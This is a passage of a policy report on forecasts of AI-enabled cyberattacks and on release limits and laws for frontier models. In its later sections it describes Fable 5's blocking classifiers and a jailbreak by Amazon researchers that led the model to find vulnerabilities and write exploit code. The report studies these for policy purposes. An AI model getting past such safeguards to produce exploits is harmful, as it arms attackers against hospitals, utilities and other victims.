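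The forecasts haven't turned out wrong yet. Halstead and Righetti don't think any released model has met their condition, and nobody has run the study that would show whether one has. A median of 2032 also leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. Still, probably few of the people who chose 2032 expected a model in April 2026 to make Halstead and Righetti doubt that date.

Other panels have revised their forecasts in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, about a survey on AI and national security, notes that many respondents had recently had to change their predictions, and that the major incidents of 2026 came after the survey closed. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should revise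 upwards about as often as downwards, so repeated upward revisions suggest that people keep underreacting to each new model.

If forecasters expect a capability later than it arrives, their forecast of damage won't necessarily be wrong by the same amount. Suppose a superforecaster accepts the survey's medians, a 5% chance of a $10 billion worm in a year without further AI progress and 15% with Elite Exploit Uplift. If uplift has a 10% chance of arriving in time, the overall chance is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. If uplift has a 50% chance, the total is 10%. With the experts' medians of 12% and 41%, the same change raises the total from 15% to about 27%. These totals are somewhat high because the uplift scenario also assumes an open-weight model without safeguards.

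### Which estimates can be compared

People often compare Sentinel's 14% estimate, given in Sempere's *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (2026), with figures for quite different events. For example, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists cyberattacks among the five, but groups them with weapons and mass harm.

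| Source | Event | Threshold | Period | Condition on AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Any cyberattack or campaign | Over $15 billion | Year to April 20, 2027 | None | 14% |
| Halstead and Righetti, model | Data-damaging worm | About $1 billion | One year | No further progress | 4% with their own inputs, 38% with experts', 26% with superforecasters' |
| Halstead and Righetti, survey | Data-damaging worm | $10 billion | 2026 | No further progress | About 12% (experts), 5% (superforecasters) |
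| Halstead and Righetti, survey | Data-damaging worm | $10 billion | 2026 | Elite Exploit Uplift, open weights, no safeguards | 41% (experts), 15% (superforecasters) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | State attack disrupting infrastructure in 19 countries | Low, such as a two-hour outage | To July 1, 2026 | Attackers make substantial use of AI | 4% at closing |
| NCSC | Ransomware attack on British infrastructure | None | By 2028 | Malware is AI-powered | 80% to 90% |
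| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event of any kind | 50 deaths or $100 billion | By end of 2050 | AI drives the event | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| MIT | Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or civilisation-scale intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | Current practices continue | Above 10% |

The two survey rows are the most directly comparable, because the same people were asked about the same event and only the AI condition changed. Both groups thought the risk would roughly triple.

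The survey can also be compared cautiously with the model. Halstead and Righetti's own inputs give 4% for the $1 billion worm, while the median superforecaster gave 5% for the $10 billion worm. Every worm that costs $10 billion also costs more than $1 billion, so the larger event can't be more likely than the smaller one. The survey and the model therefore disagree, even though the two figures are close.

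Sentinel's 14% is roughly comparable with the survey's baseline figures, since the thresholds and periods are similar. If the superforecasters' 5% estimate for worms is right, at least nine percentage points of Sentinel's estimate must come from other kinds of attack, from AI progress, or from a different interpretation of history. Sentinel doesn't say how much comes from each.

Ranking the other rows against these would be pointless, because their events range from a brief ransomware attack to a catastrophe. SaferAI's results are estimates of yearly losses from many ordinary attacks, so they don't belong in the table.

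### How much the base rate depends on what counts

From 2009 to 2025, NotPetya was the only worm to cause about $10 billion in damage, which is a rate of one event in 17 years. If such events occur at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−1/17), or about 6%.

The table repeats that calculation with other choices about what to count. The loss figures are Johansmeyer's, except where a row changes them.

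| What counts | Events | Years | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms of $10 billion or more since 2009 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| All cyberattacks of $10 billion or more since 2009 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| The same, with the highest estimate for the MOVEit attack | 2 | 17 | 11% |
| All cyberattacks of $1 billion or more since 2009 | 5 | 17 | 25% |
| Worms of $10 billion or more since 1998 | 10 | 28 | 30% |
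| The same, if the early totals are ten times too high | 1 | 28 | 4% |

Counting all cyberattacks doesn't change how many reach the $10 billion threshold unless the $1 billion estimate for the MOVEit attack is badly wrong. MOVEit is a file-transfer program that criminals exploited in 2023 to steal data from its users. Johansmeyer gives the $1 billion estimate in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Another published method, which multiplies the number of stolen records by a cost per record, puts the damage as high as $15.8 billion. By that method, one reinsurance company would have lost about $200 million, nearly 80% of a year's premiums, but it announced no such loss. This is a good argument against the high figure, but the $1 billion estimate rests on private conversations with insurance executives, so outsiders can't check it.

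At the $1 billion threshold, the wider count raises the number of attacks from two to five. It adds MOVEit and the 2024 attacks on the health payments firm Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK to the two worms of 2017. It leaves out the CrowdStrike failure, which was an accident. MOVEit and CDK only just meet the threshold, and without them the chance falls to 16%. Johansmeyer also excludes attacks with a single victim, so this record would omit the theft of $6.34 billion from Binance in October 2026, although the theft would count towards a question about any cyberattack.

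The disputed early worms matter most at the $10 billion threshold. Accepting their published totals raises the yearly chance of an attack that large to 30%, higher than most forecasts that allow for AI. But the ten worms were not spread evenly, since four struck in 2003 and only seven of the 28 years had any.

Even with the narrowest count, one event is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. If the yearly chance were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of at least one such worm in 17 years, and if it were 25%, there would be a 5% chance of no more than one. The superforecasters' 5% and the experts' 12% both fall well within this range, so the record isn't enough to tell which group was nearer the truth.

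### Too few events to check

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 14% likely happen about 14% of the time. Nobody can check this for $15 billion cyberattacks. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of such an attack at 14% and another puts it at 5%. A year without an attack is 86% likely under the first forecast and 95% likely under the second, so it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 23 such years in a row to favour the second by ten to one, and by then both forecasts would be useless for other reasons.

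Forecasters can argue that they should be judged on more frequent events. If a team gave a 14% chance to each of a hundred smaller security events, about 14 should happen. If only five did, that would show that the team tends to overestimate. This test is useful only if skill at forecasting small events carries over to large ones. Epoch AI's review gives some reason to doubt that it does, because people who were right about most benchmarks were less reliable on revenue, public concern and risk levels. Halstead and Righetti's respondents also knew that nobody would score their answers about hypothetical studies, so they had less reason to be careful.

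### Small and unrepresentative samples

The worm survey's second wave had four experts, whom the organisers chose partly because they were easy to reach. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) showed a 19% chance based on only three forecasters, and its title doesn't define "large-scale" or "important". Readers can learn almost nothing from such a figure, even though it appears on a well-known forecasting site.

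Adding respondents doesn't make a biased sample representative, but the bias may not lead to the exaggeration a critic might expect. Three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, yet they underestimated hacking ability and revenue. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

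Halstead and Righetti defend small panels by citing research in which a group's median estimate is more accurate than its members' individual estimates. They attribute this to random and systematic errors both tending to cancel out. That overstates the effect, because systematic errors cancel only when people make different ones.

### Shared sources and uncertain attribution

Many of these forecasters rely on the same sources, so they can make the same errors. Every respondent to the worm survey received the same summary, and Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign informed both the survey's second wave and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question. Sentinel's newsletter links to Wikipedia for its precedents. Johansmeyer collected 93 loss estimates for 24 events, but ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones that were probably copied from each other.

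Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra forecasters. If half of the variance in each forecaster's error comes from sources that everyone has read, the average of 13 forecasts is slightly less accurate than the average of two forecasts with independent errors. When Sentinel, the experts and the superforecasters all give figures between 5% and 15%, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that range than it appears.

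Attribution is a separate problem because it affects both what a forecast means and whether it is right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's background material cites a survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, yet no attack met the initiative's criteria in six months. Both findings can be true if most of the attacks were minor or came from criminals, but it is also hard for a victim to know whether an attacker used AI.

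Forecasters can avoid deciding which attacks were due to AI by forecasting all attacks twice, once assuming an advance in AI and once assuming none. But only one of those assumptions will come true, so nobody can score the difference between the two forecasts.

### Is a rough number better than a hunch?

Critics of numerical estimates worry that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Halstead and Righetti accept that people may put too much weight on single figures, especially when experts disagree deeply. They reply that the alternative is usually intuition, which is also biased and is harder to correct. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not realize that one means 2% and the other 40%.

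A numerical estimate gives critics more to work with than a word like "significant" when forecasters show their reasoning. Sentinel named its precedents, so a reader can see that its 14% relies on disputed loss figures and can adjust it. Halstead and Righetti published their inputs, so a reader can see that criminal gangs account for much of the gap between their estimate and the superforecasters'. Readers can't examine the 19% from three forecasters in this way, and "we don't know" would have been a better answer.

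Rough numbers are enough for some decisions. Halstead and Righetti estimate that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year. If that condition were met and a programme to speed up patching prevented a tenth of the added damage, it would save $100 million to $1 billion a year. A $20 million programme would be worth paying for anywhere in that range, and would still break even if the added damage were a fifth of the low estimate. For a $300 million programme, the range is too wide to show whether the savings would exceed the cost, and officials who used the midpoint to justify the spending would be claiming more than the estimate supports.

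### What would improve the estimates

Forecasting teams could most easily improve their estimates by sharing a set of questions. Each team could estimate the chance of a cyberattack in the next year that costs at least $1 billion, then do the same for $10 billion and $100 billion, using one written rule on whether customers' losses count. Publishing the individual answers and the main sources behind each would show how much of the agreement was independent.

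Teams should also repeat the questions on fixed dates and after major events. They could state in advance how a given result would change their minds. In the laboratory-skills study, forecasters predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement from AI. Respondents to the worm survey have in effect already made a similar commitment in their answers about Elite Exploit Uplift.

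For future surveys, Halstead and Righetti recommend a larger sample and suggest the Delphi method. In the laboratory-skills study, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. This agreement is useful if the new evidence caused it, but forecasters may also have copied the majority. Organisers could distinguish the two by asking for a new forecast after showing the evidence and another after the discussion.

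Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, where the 2025 forecasts were weakest. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a follow-up survey with questions on both uplift and benchmarks. Its results will show whether forecasters who underestimated AI's hacking ability in 2025 had corrected for it a year later.

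## Proposed limits on AI models and proposed laws

In GovAI's worm survey, respondents assumed by default that anyone could download a model able to write elite exploits. An AI company can prevent this for its own model by restricting its release. Governments have also begun to influence these decisions, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Three ways to release a model

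Halstead and Righetti compare three policies for a model with this ability. In the first, the company publishes the model's weights (the files needed to run it) with no safeguards. In the second, it keeps the weights on its own computers, trains the model to refuse requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits, and watches how customers use it. In the third, the public gets the guarded version while selected defenders get an unrestricted one, and after four months the company publishes the weights. In the survey, the defenders were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters.

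The best argument for open weights is that no company can vet everyone who has something to defend. A water utility's contractor or a volunteer programmer could run the model on private code without asking permission, and no supplier or government could cut them off. But any attacker could use the model too, and the company couldn't withdraw it if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

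Respondents thought that providing access through a company would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. GovAI considers these the people most willing to release a worm, so stopping them would help a lot. Respondents were less hopeful about stopping stronger attackers, who might steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell elite exploits to everyone else. The survey assumed security that could probably defeat a moderate effort by an individual hacker, which would be weak protection against a state. Providers also struggle to tell criminals from legitimate researchers, so refusals take abilities away from defenders too.

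Early access is the only one of the three policies that gives defenders something attackers lack. It should stop any attacker who can't steal the model or get past the public version's safeguards, but only for the four months it lasts.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both judged that either restricted policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with unrestricted open weights. Individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small effect. Many doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and so many flaws to prioritize. Some thought the later open release would cancel the benefit.

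Halstead and Righetti's figures on patching support the doubt that four months is long enough. They think users of widely used software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. If a software maker finds a flaw and releases a patch in the first month, most users will have installed it by the end of the fourth. If the patch comes out in the third month, many machines could still be exposed when the weights are released.

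Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a milder version of the third policy, because the company followed early access with a public model that has safeguards instead of releasing open weights. The objection about the later release therefore doesn't apply until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

### What companies do now

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two, "High" and "Critical". A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. Models with either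 rating can still be released, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating.

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products: Fable 5, which is for the public and has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which is for vetted defenders and has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's main cyber safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sorts those requests into four categories.

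| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of physical equipment | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until the company can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
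| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do work in the second category every day. The access programmes are meant to restore those abilities to people who can prove who they are and that they have permission to attack a system.

Fable 5's safeguards seem to have held fairly well, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built them. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them before the model's launch. By June 30, 2026, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Testers had found narrower ones, and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal one eventually. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate. The lack of known cyber misuse of its strongest models could mean that the safeguards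 work or that its detectors miss some attackers.

Companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted a five-level scale with several partners. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other factors.

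Judging risk by what is added to existing abilities is sensible for a single jailbreak. If it were the rule for releasing models, though, each company could show that its model adds little to what its rivals already offer, while the abilities available to attackers grow with every release. A regulator would need to track attackers' total abilities as well as what each model adds.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

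Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government ordered it by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

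The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if it were. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

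Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

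On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed the change. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

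If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the order kept very little from attackers. But almost everything publicly known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play it down. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong.

Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check it, a British hospital's security team would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality.

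### A voluntary review that few can see

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and may help choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

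There was soon reason to doubt that the arrangement was voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The public release followed on July 9. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published *What Should Be Done* (2026), argues that the order created involuntary pre-approval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the political left.

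The government finished the detailed framework in August but hasn't published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on it, describes secure storage for models under review, detailed records of who uses them, and limits on access by the developer's own employees. The framework doesn't clearly define which abilities make a model a national security risk.

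Keeping the test secret is defensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. Hiding the rules about who must do what is harder to defend, because a small developer can't prepare for a review it has never seen described, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats rival companies alike.

The framework also excludes open-weight models. This spares their developers the burden of review, but it means the review can only give defenders time until open-weight models catch up.

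### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have the best-known laws on frontier models. Illinois has also passed one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
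| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties on cyber risk | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; protect unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model against theft |
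| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Strongest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a recall |

The state laws mostly require companies to write down their own rules and follow them. A company whose framework tolerated a high risk of cyberattacks would comply as long as it followed that framework. California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits its law further. The strongest defence of these laws is that published promises can be enforced and that outsiders can compare them with what a company does.

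The EU law goes further. Its code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, lists cyberattacks among the risks they must assess. Providers of open-weight models that pose systemic risk are not exempt from the main duties. Under Article 93, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early date often cited Article 93. The June directive came two days after the survey closed, and it didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. The OpenAI case may fit the question better, though a company agreeing to a government request may not count as a government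 restriction.

Coverage under all three laws depends on how much computing went into a model. That amount is easy to check, but it is an increasingly poor guide to the model's hacking ability, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. A direct test of hacking ability, like the one in the US order, would be a better basis for coverage.

### Mandatory testing and incident reports

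By December, members of Congress had three serious bills for controlling frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is a draft. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

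None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a change from earlier in the year. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about dangerous models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's plan would write the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

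Opponents say that mandatory testing would slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. Stratfor makes this argument about the June restrictions. A fixed deadline would answer most of this objection. A 30-day review, for example, is short compared with the four to seven months by which leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking tests in mid-2026. An open-ended review, or a sudden order to disconnect foreign customers, could do much more commercial damage.

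The legal objection is harder to answer for open weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the US constitution's protection of free speech probably doesn't cover model weights, but that restricting an open release would still be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban before publication. American courts seldom allow prior restraints. Supporters can reply that courts would be more likely to uphold a narrow rule based on a model's measured ability to attack than a general licence. Just Security adds that a president can't create a licensing system unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorises it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order has nevertheless created what such a law would most need, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

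Broader incident-reporting requirements would be easier to pass and would also help forecasters. California's rules mainly cover incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, so companies often don't have to report near misses. Critics usually object that companies will investigate less thoroughly if a report can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal. Lawmakers can reduce that fear by keeping reports confidential and limiting their use in court. A 2015 US law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and the House draft from June would extend it to 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Someone must still be able to check confidential reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting developers' claims on faith.

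### Duties for software makers and users

Limits on AI models don't fix flaws in existing software, so some proposals target the people who make or run it. Software liability would let victims sue a maker whose carelessness made an attack possible. An EU directive that member states must apply by December 9, 2026 treats software as a product and can hold makers liable for failing to supply security updates. However, it compensates only individuals, and most losses from a worm fall on businesses.

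Software makers object that nobody can write flawless code and that unlimited claims would ruin small firms. The common reply is a safe harbour, which protects makers who follow good practice. AI makes good practice easier to define. If a $20,000 search with a widely available model would have found a flaw, the maker of a profitable product would have trouble explaining why it never ran one. This argument does not extend to unpaid volunteers, and the EU directive exempts free software developed outside a business.

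Liability for software makers wouldn't have prevented WannaCry, because Microsoft had already released a patch that many victims hadn't installed. A duty to install patches addresses this problem. In 2021 the US cyber agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually within two weeks. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026, these makers have had to report flaws within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using them.

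A strict patching deadline could do harm in a hospital that has good reason to delay. A better rule would let the hospital isolate the affected machine instead and come with money or staff. Trump's order takes a step in this direction by telling agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.

### Public insurance and international agreements

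Insurers limit their cover for the largest cyberattacks because one worm could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, and states made both of the 2017 worms. Some insurers and researchers therefore want governments to share extreme losses. A possible model is the American terrorism insurance scheme, in which the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme.

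Critics expect companies to spend less on security if taxpayers carry the risk. Deductibles help limit this effect, as would covering only customers who patch promptly and keep tested backups. The more serious problem is that insurers cover so few losses today. If insurance paid for 10% of an $85 billion attack, a scheme that reimbursed insurers would leave victims with $76.5 billion in uninsured losses. The scheme would make a large difference only if it led insurers to sell far more cover.

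Compliance with international agreements on state hacking is hard to verify because governments can hack in secret and investigators often can't prove who was responsible. In 2015, UN members endorsed a norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, but the NotPetya cyberattack followed two years later. Even an imperfect norm still gives victims grounds for joint sanctions.

An agreement on testing models would be easier to check, since few companies can build the strongest ones and doing so requires large data centres. OpenAI argues that the United States is well placed to help shape such cooperation, because its government has classified intelligence and secure computing that companies lack. Leading American developers already work with Britain's testing institute and have signed the EU's code of practice. But Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that by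 October it was unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevented companies from sharing covered models with other governments. If it does, allies may have to prepare their hospitals and power grids for models they haven't been able to test.
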